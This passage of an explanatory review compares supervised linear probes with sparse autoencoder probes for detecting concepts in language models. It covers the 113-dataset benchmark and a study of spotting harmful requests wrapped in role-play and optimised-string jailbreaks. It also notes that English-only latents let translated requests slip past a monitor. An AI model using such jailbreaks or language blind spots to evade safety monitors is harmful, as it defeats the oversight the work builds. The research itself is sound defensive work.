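# When supervised linear probes beat sparse autoencoder features on practical tasks

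## Linear probes, sparse autoencoders and how they are compared

Linear probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are tools for reading the internal state of a neural network, usually a large language model. A linear probe is a small classifier trained on labelled examples to detect one chosen property of a text, such as whether a user is asking for help with a crime. An SAE is a separate network that learns, without labels, to break the model's internal state into thousands or millions of units. Many of these units respond to something a person can recognise, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or books about neuroscience.

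Researchers built SAEs hoping to catalogue everything a model represents. Several groups have since tested whether SAE units are better than probes for detecting or changing a known concept when labelled examples are available. Mostly they have not been. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) conclude that directions fitted to labelled data beat SAE units on the benchmarks of named concepts they reviewed. There are exceptions, and judging the results takes some knowledge of how the two methods work.

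### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers, or vector. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes an adjustment and adds it to the vector. This running total is called the residual stream, and *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) describes it as the bottleneck between earlier layers and everything after them. An activation is the vector that the model holds at one layer for one token. Gemma 2 9B, a Google model whose weights anyone can download, has 42 layers, and each activation in its residual stream has 3,584 entries.

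Single neurons in a network rarely have one clear meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore work from two hypotheses about where else the meaning lies.

Under the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and an activation that reaches further along that direction expresses the concept more strongly. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that older systems assigned to single words: "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands close to "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, wrote the idea as a sum. If the concepts have strengths s₁, s₂, s₃ and directions d₁, d₂, d₃, then the activation is

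x = s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + s₃d₃ + …

The superposition hypothesis is that a model stores more concepts than its activations have dimensions. In a space of n dimensions, only n directions can all be perpendicular to one another, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to represent five concepts in two dimensions. When every concept was always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as the points of a pentagon.

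Concepts represented as directions in a regular pentagon interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a reading along one picks up about 31% of whatever lies along the next. This does little harm if the two concepts seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how much of this carries over from toy networks to real ones.

A linear probe requires only that the one concept it targets be readable along some direction in the model's activations. An SAE requires more, because its training is meant to recover all the concept directions at once and relies on few of them being active at any moment.

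### The linear probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers. A probe has trainable parts of its own, takes a reading at any layer, and leaves the network itself untouched. Their networks sorted images into many categories. For a yes-or-no question about text, the usual probe is logistic regression:

p = sigmoid(w·x + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

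Here x is the activation, w contains one weight for each entry of x, and b is a constant that shifts the threshold. The product w·x is the weighted sum of the entries, and the sigmoid maps w·x + b to a value between 0 and 1, so p can be read as a probability. For example, if x = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1, 0.5, −2) and b = 0, the weighted sum is 2 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, and the sigmoid turns that into about 0.62.

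Training looks for the w and b that minimise the cross-entropy loss over N labelled examples, with y = 1 for a positive example and y = 0 for a negative one:

loss = −(1/N) Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ] + λ‖w‖²

The toy activation contributes 0.47 if its true label is 1 and 0.97 if its true label is 0, and the contribution grows without limit as the probe becomes more confident of the wrong answer. The last term penalises large weights. This matters because a probe on Gemma 2 9B has 3,585 numbers to fit, often from a thousand examples or fewer. With more dimensions than examples, a linear classifier can nearly always separate its training set perfectly, even if the labels are random, so only scores on held-out examples show how well the probe works. The problem is convex, as Alain and Bengio point out, so the fitting procedure cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best.

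A simpler method needs no optimisation. It sets w to the difference in means, which is the average activation of the positive examples minus that of the negative ones.

A successful probe shows only that the information can be read from the activations. In a network for recognising handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that a probe's error fell from 8% to 2% as they moved it through untrained layers. This limitation is acceptable for detecting dangerous requests, but explaining why a model answered as it did requires intervening on the activations to find out whether the model uses the information the probe reads.

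### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE takes the same activation and rebuilds it from a small number of parts. It has an encoder and a decoder:

f = ReLU(E x + b)

x̂ = D f + c

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Training sets the matrices E and D and the vectors b and c. Each entry of the list f is the strength of one latent on the current token. The number of latents, called the width of the SAE, is far larger than the number of entries in x. Each column of D is the direction of one latent, so the decoder adds up directions in proportion to their strengths, as in the sum that Elhage and colleagues wrote down. Much of the earlier literature calls latents "features", but Lieberum and colleagues prefer "latent" to distinguish the units an SAE has learned from the concepts the model is thought to use.

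No labels enter the training. It minimises, over billions of tokens,

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the squared size of the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild. The second, the L1 penalty, increases with the strength of the latents and so pushes most of them to zero on any given token. Without it, a wide SAE could copy the activation by using all its latents at once, which would explain nothing. Training could still lower the penalty without making the latents sparser, by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to match. Lieberum and colleagues prevent this by fixing the length of each direction at one.

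Newer designs control sparsity more directly. A TopK SAE keeps only the K strongest latents on each token. The JumpReLU SAEs in Gemma Scope, which Lieberum and colleagues released for the Gemma 2 models, learn a threshold for each latent and penalise the number of active latents rather than their total strength. The average number of active latents per token is called the L0, and a lower L0 means a sparser SAE.

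Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. The widest SAE had about 34 million latents, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. Its reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to about a third that no latent captures. About 65% of the SAE's latents never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens.

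The encoder for a single latent is a linear probe with a threshold. It takes a weighted sum of the entries of x, adds a constant and sets negative results to zero. A probe learns its weights from labelled examples of one concept, whereas a latent's weights come from training the autoencoder to reconstruct every activation using few latents.

The latents can't contain any information about the text that the activation lacks, because the encoder computes them from the activation alone. An SAE can therefore help with detection only by putting the same information into a more usable form. This can make an important difference, as Alain and Bengio illustrate by comparing a photograph of a lion with a printout of the image's raw computer code. The printout holds at least as much information, but only the photograph would let a person recognize the danger in time to escape.

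### Text labels for latents

Latents come without labels, and nobody can inspect millions of them by hand, so researchers use another language model to describe them. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open pipeline for this. They run 10 million tokens of text through the model and record where each latent fires. For each latent, they then show an "explainer" model, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 snippets of 32 tokens each, with the firing tokens marked and their strengths listed, and ask for a short description. To score the description, they give it to a language model with a new mix of snippets and ask it to pick out the ones on which the latent fires. They estimate that writing the descriptions costs about $200 per million latents.

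An explainer shown only the snippets that activate a latent most strongly tends to write a precise description that fits them but misses weaker examples. The description can become too broad to be useful if the snippets are drawn evenly from every level of activation. Paulo and colleagues found that explanations based on randomly sampled snippets covered more of a latent's behaviour, but sometimes captured its strongest cases less well.

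Even a careful pipeline for describing latents makes mistakes that matter for detection. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a latent that identified places in Italy almost perfectly. Its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so anyone searching the descriptions for Italy would have missed it.

High average interpretability scores also provide little reassurance. Shi and colleagues describe a control experiment in which Korznikov and colleagues froze parts of an SAE at their random starting values, or kept them close to those values, and trained the rest. These SAEs scored 0.87 on automatic interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, so latents can have reasonably good descriptions even when training contributed little to their directions.

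### Three ways to use latents on a known task

The phrase "using SAE features" covers three procedures, which consume very different amounts of labelled data.

To detect deception, a user can search the text labels for "deception" and use the strength of the matching latent as a score. This requires no labelled examples of deceptive and honest text. However, the method depends on the description being accurate and on the latent firing whenever deception occurs, including in forms missing from the explainer's 40 snippets.

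A researcher with labelled examples can instead run them through the SAE and pick the latent that best separates the positives from the negatives. The researcher doesn't use the latent's text label to choose it, but may use the label afterwards as an explanation. Although the SAE was trained without labels, the detector depends on them because the researcher used labelled data to choose one latent from many thousands.

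The SAE probe goes further and fits a classifier to several latents together. Kantamneni and colleagues first compute, for every latent i, the gap between its average strength on the two groups:

gapᵢ = | average of fᵢ on positives − average of fᵢ on negatives |

They keep the k latents with the largest gaps and train a logistic regression on those k strengths, with a penalty that drives unhelpful weights to zero. The result is a k-sparse SAE probe. The SAEs have between 16,000 and a million latents, and they use k = 16 for probes that a person can easily read and k = 128 for better performance. The labels determine both which latents enter the probe and how much each one counts.

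Confusing these procedures leads to bad inferences. An SAE probe that matches an ordinary probe is no evidence that anyone could have found the concept without labelled data. Similarly, if a latent chosen by its description performs poorly, that is little evidence of how well the same SAE would do if someone used labelled data to choose the latent.

### Scoring a detector, and steering

Most of the detection experiments report the AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. (Kantamneni and colleagues call it AUC.) Suppose a probe gives three harmful prompts the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three harmless prompts the scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The harmful prompt scores higher in eight of the nine possible harmful-harmless pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 on average and a perfect ordering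 gives 1.0.

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same wherever the alarm threshold is set. Accuracy changes with the threshold, and the same probe gets four of the six prompts right at 0.5 but five at 0.35. The AUROC is therefore convenient for comparing methods, but a working monitor needs a threshold, and when harmful prompts are very rare, even a detector with a high AUROC can raise mostly false alarms.

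Each token in a prompt has its own activation. Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token's activation in their main experiments. The alternative is pooling, which combines the scores or activations of many tokens into one value for the whole text, for example by taking the maximum. If the SAE method uses pooling and the probe does not, the comparison tests pooling as much as it tests SAEs.

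The examples in the test set matter at least as much as the metric. An ordinary test uses examples from the same source as the training data, while an out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses examples of a different kind. For instance, the training prompts may be in English and the test prompts in French, or the training set may contain plain harmful requests while the test set wraps such requests in a jailbreak, which is wording meant to get past a model's refusals. OOD tests are closer to real use. They also expose a detector that has learned an incidental feature of its training data, such as the formatting of the website that supplied all the harmful examples.

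Unlike detection, steering changes what the model does. In the simplest method, a researcher adds a multiple of a direction d to the activation x while the model is running, so that x becomes x + αd. The direction can come from a probe, a difference in means, or an SAE. With an SAE, the researcher can also fix latent i at a chosen strength t, which amounts to adding (t − fᵢ) times that latent's direction. Steering succeeds when the intended change appears in the output and little else changes. A larger α may bring out more of the concept but reduce the model's ability to write sensibly or follow instructions, so a fair comparison has to measure both effects at more than one value of α. Distributed alignment search is a supervised method for finding which directions carry a variable in a model's computation.

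### Why an SAE probe might have won

The uses that Bricken and colleagues foresaw for their SAEs in 2023 included monitoring a network for a specific concept. The argument that SAEs would do this better than ordinary probes came later and is reasonable. An ordinary probe is dense, with thousands of weights that mean nothing individually. Many incidental patterns in the training data, such as prompt length, punctuation or a frequent topic, can each influence those weights. A 16-sparse SAE probe has only sixteen weights, and if the SAE works as intended, each corresponds to a recognisable concept. Such a probe can end up detecting website formatting only if one of its sixteen latents represents formatting, and a person reading the list can then remove that latent.

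Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, expected on these grounds that a sparse probe on good latents would pick up fewer spurious correlations than a dense one, and they tested this on harmful requests in unfamiliar jailbreaks. Kantamneni and colleagues extended the reasoning, expecting latents to help most when there are few labelled examples, one class is rare, some of the labels are wrong, or the test prompts differ from the training prompts. A large, clean and balanced training set should be enough on its own to find a good direction. With only ten examples, a probe should benefit from what an SAE appears to have already learned from billions of tokens.

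The argument depends on the SAE having one or a few latents for the concept, and on these firing as reliably on unfamiliar instances as on familiar ones. Either assumption can fail. The argument also understates how freely a sparse probe can fit the data, because the probe's sixteen latents are chosen from 131,000, and on a small training set some latents will separate the two classes by luck. In October 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues noted in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* that many of the predicted benefits of SAE latents had yet to appear. After their own experiments, Smith and colleagues reported that they had become less confident in the reasoning that led them to expect an advantage.

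Researchers are also interested in SAEs because they can reduce the need for labelled examples. A probe takes very little computing, but every new concept requires new labelled examples. An SAE takes one large training run and then supplies candidate latents for any number of concepts, including ones nobody had in mind when the run began. To train Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total, Lieberum and colleagues used more than a fifth of the computing power that went into training GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020. They released the SAEs for free, so researchers who work on Gemma 2 don't have to train their own, though a team with a new model would. SAEs reduce the need for labelled examples only when a text label is good enough to pick the latent. An SAE probe needs the same labelled examples as an ordinary probe, as well as a trained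 SAE.

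## The test on 113 classification datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE probes help when an ordinary probe is hard to train. They collected 113 datasets, each built around one yes-or-no question about a text, and then degraded the training data in controlled ways. Some questions concern wording, such as whether a text contains the phrase "living room" or whether a piece of code is in Python. Others require the model to recall a fact, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball. Still others require judgement, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. The texts are 5 to 1,024 tokens long. Each test set has at least 100 examples, and the average is 1,945.

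Some of these tasks are trivial for an ordinary linear probe. Its AUROC is 1.000 on the "living room" task, but 0.856 on one of the entailment tasks and 0.618 on identifying medical texts about digestive diseases. Kantamneni and colleagues list separate scores for 60 of the datasets, and the ordinary probe reaches 1.000 on at least eleven of them, where an SAE probe can at best tie.

### The competing probes

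In the main experiments every probe reads Gemma 2 9B at layer 20, from the last token only. Five baseline methods take the activation itself as input:

- logistic regression, the usual linear probe
- PCA regression, which first reduces the activations to the few directions along which they vary most
- k-nearest neighbours, which labels a text according to the most similar training examples
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees
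- a multilayer perceptron, here a small neural network with one to three hidden layers

Kantamneni and colleagues tried ten settings of each method, such as different penalty strengths, and kept the one that scored best on labelled examples held back from training (validation data). They held back a fifth of the examples when they had more than 128. When they had fewer, they usually repeated the training, holding back a different small part each time. Logistic regression was the best baseline more often than any other method.

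The SAE probes are logistic regressions on the k latents whose average activation differs most between positive and negative training texts. This rule favours latents that fire strongly. A latent that averages 6 on positives and 4 on negatives ranks above one that averages 0.5 on positives and never fires on negatives, although the second may separate the classes far better. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) reused the rule in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* and pointed out this weakness. They added that, according to Kantamneni and colleagues, correcting for each latent's scale helps when k is below 32 but is unnecessary for larger k. The main experiments used k = 16 and k = 128, so the 16-latent probes may have performed somewhat below their best.

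Gemma Scope offers many SAEs for layer 20, and Kantamneni and colleagues tried them all in a preliminary run. Probes improved as k grew. The width of the SAE hardly mattered, but SAEs with a higher L0 gave better probes, so they used the SAE with the highest L0 at each of three widths (16,000, 131,000 and a million latents). The sparser SAEs did worse even though sparsity is supposed to make latents useful. Tyagi and Heimersheim saw something similar when they trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to recognise spam. An SAE with 262,000 latents and an L0 of 259 did worse than one with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 408.

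Kantamneni and colleagues picked the SAEs and the values of k partly from test scores. They acknowledge this as a slight leak, and it can only have helped the SAE probes. But they picked layer 20 because the baselines did best there, which favored the baselines.

### The quiver of arrows

The test compares six SAE probes (three SAEs, each with two values of k) with five baselines. If all eleven methods were equally good and their test scores differed only by luck, an SAE probe would have the top test score on about six of every eleven datasets. SAEs would therefore win more often than not in a comparison of each side's best test scores.

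Kantamneni and colleagues avoid this with a procedure they call the "quiver of arrows". The quiver is the set of methods a practitioner has to hand, and SAE probes are a new arrow. For each dataset they

1. train the five baselines, choose the one with the best validation AUROC, and record its AUROC on the test set;
2. add the SAE probes to the options, choose again by validation AUROC, and record the test AUROC of whichever method comes out on top;
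3. subtract the first test score from the second.

Suppose logistic regression scores 0.93 on validation data and 0.91 on test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.94 and 0.90. A practitioner who chooses by validation score picks the SAE probe and gets 0.90 on the test, 0.01 less than they would have got without the SAE probe as an option. If the SAE probe had scored 0.92 on validation data, the practitioner would have picked logistic regression anyway, and the difference would be zero whatever the SAE probe's test score.

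Test scores play no part in the choice, which prevents cherry-picking. An SAE probe that would do very well on the test counts only if it is selected based on the validation data, and one that was just lucky on the validation data loses its advantage on the test. The procedure also measures how much a practitioner would benefit from having SAEs available.

This test can understate the value of SAE probes, as Kantamneni and colleagues concede. Adding six SAE probes to the candidates gives six more chances for one to score well on validation data by accident and replace a baseline that would do better on test data. They therefore also compared the average test scores of SAE probes and logistic regression directly, and the SAE probes still scored lower.

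### Ample data, scarce data and rare classes

With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. This was expected, because an SAE discards part of the activation.

SAE probes had a better chance of helping when training data was scarce. Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the comparison at 20 training-set sizes, from 2 examples to 1,024, and adding SAE probes brought no meaningful average gain at any of them. With only a handful of examples, many methods get a perfect validation score, and Kantamneni and colleagues broke ties in favour of SAE probes. At the smallest sizes, the practitioner in this experiment would therefore usually use an SAE probe whenever it scored as well as the alternatives. If latents gave a real advantage with few examples, the average should have risen there.

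The class imbalance test varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95% in 19 steps, with the same proportions in the test set. The procedure tended to choose SAE probes at the more extreme ratios, but again there was no average gain.

The data for a monitor of rare misbehaviour may contain far fewer than 5% positives. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained several kinds of probe on between one and ten spam emails, and compared balanced training sets with sets that also included 1,750 ordinary emails. The extra negatives raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 across the five best kinds of probe, but the benefit disappeared with 50 to 150 positives. Ordinary text is easy to collect, so extra negatives may provide some of the help that researchers hoped to get from latents. However, spam is an easy concept for a modern model, and Tyagi and Heimersheim caution that their result may not carry over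 to subtle misalignment.

Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the experiments on layer 16 of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, using an SAE with 128,000 latents and an L0 of 55. The SAE probes had no overall advantage with ample data, scarce data, imbalanced classes or noisy labels, though they performed clearly better on a few datasets, which had not happened with Gemma.

### Noisy labels and changed inputs

The quiver of arrows works only if the validation data resembles the test data. When a researcher flips 30% of the training labels, 30% of the validation labels are wrong too, so the method with the best validation score may not be the best on clean labels. The test inputs can also differ from the validation inputs. If the validation texts are in English and the test texts in French, a method can score well in validation and still fail in French. In both conditions, Kantamneni and colleagues dropped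 the selection step and compared logistic regression with a single SAE probe.

The label-noise test used the SAE with 16,000 latents and k = 128, and flipped between none and half of the labels, in 11 steps. Logistic regression scored higher on average. The SAE probe scored higher on many individual datasets, but a practitioner could not have identified them from the noisy validation data.

The test of changed inputs covers only eight datasets, with 300 altered examples each. Two are harder versions of grammar and entailment tasks, taken from an existing benchmark. Three ask whether a text contains a given phrase, with the test texts translated out of English. The last three ask about historical figures, and the test either alters the form of the names or substitutes cartoon characters. This test used an SAE with 131,000 latents and an L0 of 114 because the website Neuronpedia had text descriptions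 of its latents. The SAE probes often held up worse than logistic regression. Eight datasets are too few to estimate the gap precisely, but they were enough to show how an SAE probe can fail.

### The living-room latent

Kantamneni and colleagues considered two explanations for the failures. The probes might rely on irrelevant latents that happened to match the labels in training, or the latents might be relevant but stop responding when the input changes. If the first explanation is correct, removing the irrelevant latents should improve the probes' performance.

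Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on three datasets where the SAE probe had done badly. For each dataset, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe the eight latents with the largest gaps. OpenAI's o1 model then ranked the descriptions by relevance to the task, with instructions to mark down any latent likely to mislead once the inputs changed. They trained probes on the top-ranked latent, the top two, and so on up to all eight. For "living room", with the test texts in French, the ranking was as follows.

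| o1's rank | What the latent responds to, according to its description | AUROC in English | AUROC in French |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Living rooms or parlours | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 2 | Settings, especially indoor ones, and times of day | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| 3 | Rooms and enclosed spaces | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| 4 | Parts of a house, such as the basement or kitchen | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| 5 | Places and attractions, in travel writing | 0.67 | 0.45 |
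| 6 | Numbers, dates and measurements | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| 7 | Technical terms from computing and engineering | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| 8 | Laboratory materials and equipment | 0.73 | 0.65 |

The probe certainly included irrelevant latents. The latent for technical terms separated the English texts with an AUROC of 0.92, presumably because of an accident in how the dataset was built, but did slightly worse than chance on the French texts. Keeping only the top-ranked latent raised the probe's AUROC by 0.024 in French and by 0.052 on the entailment task.

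Pruning failed on the third dataset, which asks whether a historical figure was a politician. The main text of the paper reports an increase of 0.077 there, but the appendix lists the pruning as a failure, and Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that the task needs all eight latents, so the change was probably a decrease. o1's ranking of the latents was also unreliable. It put the latent for laboratory equipment last, but that latent had the best French score of the eight.

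Even where pruning worked, it recovered little. The living-room latent has an AUROC of 0.99 on English test texts but 0.64 on French ones, and no choice among the other seven latents could make up the difference. Kantamneni and colleagues had GPT-4o translate "living room" into 15 languages and found that the latent fired most strongly on the English version and not at all on the French. Although the latent had an accurate description and a nearly perfect score in training, it detected an English phrase rather than the idea of a living room.

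In an earlier write-up of the project, its two lead authors, Subhash and Josh, describe the same fault in a second latent. It identified the phrase "control group" perfectly in English but didn't fire on the Spanish, German or French translations. They attribute this to the Gemma SAEs being trained mostly on English text. Logistic regression did much better than the SAE probes on the translated texts, so the activations must still have contained usable information that the chosen latents did not capture. A monitor built from such latents could look flawless when tested in English but miss the same request in another language.

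### From "absolutely something" to a null result

That earlier write-up was far more optimistic. It was originally titled "SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!" and covered about 60 datasets. Across datasets and training sizes, SAE probes beat the baselines 27% of the time, rising to 35% when there were fewer than 34 examples. With 30% of the labels flipped, SAE probes beat the baselines on more than 40% of datasets, and with more noise, on over 60%. Subhash and Josh concluded that SAE probes were a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit. The post now opens with a correction withdrawing that conclusion.

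The old method was biased both for and against SAEs. For the experiments with scarce data, Subhash and Josh chose the best of the five baselines by its test score, which made the baseline stronger than a practitioner could achieve. But they also chose their SAE, the one with a million latents and an L0 of 193, because it beat the baselines most often on the test data. They also counted wins, and a method can win on a third of datasets but have no practical use if nobody can tell in advance which third. According to the post, SAE probes had both their largest wins and their largest losses on the smallest training sets, which is roughly what one would expect if luck decided many of the results.

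In a follow-up, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Subhash and Josh say this is why the label-noise result did not hold up. When they chose between the methods by validation score, they could not reliably pick the better one, and they concluded that their earlier successes had probably been chance. They say that promising results for SAEs repeatedly faded during the project once they worked harder on the baseline. It happened again when they let the probes read every token of a text, and when they used latents to find faults in datasets, where an ordinary probe revealed the same faults with more effort.

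### How much the null result covers

One reader commented on that follow-up that even a perfect SAE, with no reconstruction error and a clear meaning for every latent, might still do worse than ordinary probes. Some of the tasks may depend on many simple concepts combined, and a probe limited to k latents can't use them all. Others may involve something that the model doesn't represent along any direction at layer 20. A dense probe can still get a decent score by combining thousands of weakly related entries in the activation vector, but a sparse probe can use only a few. The reader thought a fair test would try each method at several layers. One author replied that they would be surprised if this made much difference, but agreed that using a single layer somewhat favours ordinary probes.

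The objection matters more for judging SAEs as a scientific tool than for choosing a detector, because knowing that a perfect SAE would also have struggled doesn't help someone who needs to detect a complicated property. Still, the experiment does not show how well SAE probes could perform at the best layer for each task.

Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge similar limits. They note that probing is only a proxy for the usefulness of SAEs, that even the model's true concepts might give a probe no more than a mild advantage, and that a better-tuned SAE probe might win. A larger k might help, since scores on nearly all the datasets were still rising as k increased beyond 128, and Tyagi and Heimersheim report that the gains taper off at around 512. But a probe with hundreds of latents would lose most of the readability that made sparse probes attractive.

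Gallifant and colleagues had already reported in 2025 that SAE probes beat ordinary ones on datasets relevant to safety. Their SAE probes combined every latent across all the tokens and set each to 1 or 0 depending on whether it passed a threshold, while their ordinary probes used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the same thresholding in their own multi-token experiment, the SAE probes did worse. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, argues that the two findings need not conflict, because the studies differ in their classifiers, choice of latents, baselines and pooling. That is fair, but these differences also mean that the positive result can't be credited to the SAE alone.

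### Have newer SAEs closed the gap?

To test whether SAEs lost because the early designs were crude, Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight architectures, from the original ReLU design of October 2023 to the Matryoshka SAE of December 2024, which learns a series of nested dictionaries. All had about 16,000 latents and took activations from layer 12 of the smaller Gemma 2 2B. For each architecture, they used the L0 that gave the best average test score. Newer designs scored slightly higher at k = 16, but the trend was not statistically significant and was much smaller than the variation between datasets. Designs had become better over the same period at reconstructing activations for a given sparsity, but this did not lead to clearly better probes.

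This test can detect a large advance in SAEs, but not reliably a small one. The 113 datasets have since become a standard benchmark called "sae-probes". In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited it alongside five other measures of SAE quality and found it the most reliable of the six. When Chanin ran it five times on one SAE with k = 5, the accuracy averaged 0.800 with a standard deviation of 0.002, so a single run of each of two SAEs is enough to trust a difference of about 0.008 between them. The benchmark also distinguished well between SAEs of very different designs. But when Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each and scored them at k = 16, a different variant scored highest in each round of training.

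No large advance on the 113 datasets had appeared by late 2026. In *Shaped SAEs*, Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) describe a design that learns to reshape the activations before breaking them into latents. It beat the existing SAEs they tested at the same width on 36 other classification tasks. On the 113 datasets it improved on them only marginally, and a Matryoshka SAE did better in one comparison at a larger width. These results don't support the paper's claim that improved SAEs, including its own, have answered the objections of Kantamneni and colleagues. Noroozi and colleagues used the 113 datasets only in the standard condition, without scarce data, noisy labels or changed inputs. Where they compare SAEs with raw activations, the probe on the raw activations uses only a few entries at a time, while an ordinary linear probe on Gemma 2 2B uses all 2,304.

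*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports scores for another new training method. One SAE for Gemma 2 2B averages an AUROC of 0.79 over the 113 tasks when the probe can use a single latent, and 0.86 when it can use five. The information about a typical concept in the collection is thus spread over several latents, and no single one captures it fully. The same holds for individual tasks on the larger model, where the best latent that Kantamneni and colleagues found for basketball players scores 0.943, against 0.995 for an ordinary probe.

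The closest thing to an independent replication comes from Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*. They trained the same kind of classifier on SAE latents and on raw activations, using eight text-classification datasets. On Pythia-70M, a very small language model, both classifiers reached 92.21% accuracy. On Gemma 2 2B, the classifier was more accurate on raw activations (95.62%) than on latents from a TopK SAE (94.63%).

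Barin-Pacela and colleagues blame the directions that SAEs learn, not sparse representations themselves. They also tested dictionary learning, an older technique that has no encoder. For each new activation, it solves a small optimisation problem to find a few directions that rebuild the activation, and it improves the directions between rounds. On Gemma 2 2B it reached 95.79%, ahead of the SAE on all eight datasets and of the ordinary probe on six. Its lead over the ordinary probe is under 0.2 percentage points, and every activation needs its own optimisation, so someone who only wanted a classifier would have little reason to use it. The result does show that an unsupervised sparse method can at least match a probe on real activations. The eight datasets test only on texts like those used in training, so it is unknown whether the method would also work well on different inputs.

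## Detecting harmful intent under unfamiliar jailbreaks

Kantamneni and colleagues altered the test inputs on only eight of their datasets, few of which are relevant to safety monitoring. In a 2025 study, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues looked more closely at one safety task, detecting when a user wants help with something harmful. They tested whether probes still recognise such requests inside jailbreaks absent from the training data.

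The Google DeepMind team had worked extensively on SAEs but had no direct way to check them, because nobody has a list of the concepts a model uses. The team reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to help with a task as ambitious as catching a model that fakes good behaviour, they should already be useful for something. It wanted a task that had an objective score, interested people outside interpretability research, and seemed likely to favour SAEs.

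### Hard positives and hard negatives

The labels are based on the user's intent, regardless of how the model responds. A harmful request is still labeled harmful when the jailbreak works and the model complies, so a detector that picked up only the model's tendency to refuse would miss successful jailbreaks, which matter most.

The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. For the OOD test, Smith and colleagues instead used AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, along with an internal collection of chat prompts and a benchmark of innocent prompts that sound toxic and that models often refuse by mistake.

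They then made both classes harder to classify. They combined harmful requests with six jailbreaks so that the prompts wouldn't look harmful, using four in training and keeping two for the OOD test. Most of the six ask the model to play a character, and one adds a string of text that an optimisation procedure found. Where they had jailbreaks of different strengths, they put the weaker ones in the training set.

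The harmless prompts that look harmful keep the alarming text but change the task around it. A training prompt might ask how many words the text contains, or include it in a list of instructions and tell the model to skip that item. The OOD test prompts ask the model to repeat the text in capitals or suggest synonyms for its key words. A detector that reacts to dangerous vocabulary will raise false alarms on all of these.

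The result was 4,046 training prompts, 1,014 validation prompts and 3,850 OOD prompts.

### What the probes read, and how they scored

The model was Gemma 2 9B IT, Google's instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B. Probes were most reliable at layer 20. Smith and colleagues found that taking the maximum over all the tokens in a prompt worked only slightly better than reading just the token that marks the end of the user's turn. They suspect that the model gathers information about the harmfulness of the whole prompt at that token. Differences in pooling are therefore unlikely to explain much of the gap between the methods on this task.

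The ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and about 0.999 on the OOD prompts. In roughly one in a thousand harmful-harmless pairs of OOD prompts, it scored the harmless prompt above the harmful one, despite the new jailbreaks and sources. Smith and colleagues had not expected a linear probe to do so well on what seemed a complex task.

Single latents were much worse. Even the best latent in the original Gemma Scope SAEs could not separate the two classes in the training set. Probes that combined five or more latents came close to the ordinary probe. With about 20, they fitted the training set and were nearly perfect on new prompts of the familiar kind. But they lost more accuracy on the OOD prompts than the ordinary probe did, which was the opposite of what Smith and colleagues had predicted.

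They chose the latents in two ways. The first method, which Kantamneni and colleagues also used, picked the latents whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples. The second fitted a regression with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, then refitted it on the remaining latents. Both gave similar results, so the first method's tendency to favour strongly firing latents probably didn't matter much here.

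The detailed results describe the remaining OOD gap as generally small, while the summary calls the sparse probes distinctly worse. Both descriptions can be fair when scores are this close to the maximum, because a fall from 0.999 to 0.99 looks trivial but means ten times as many misordered pairs.

### Fine-tuning the SAEs on conversations

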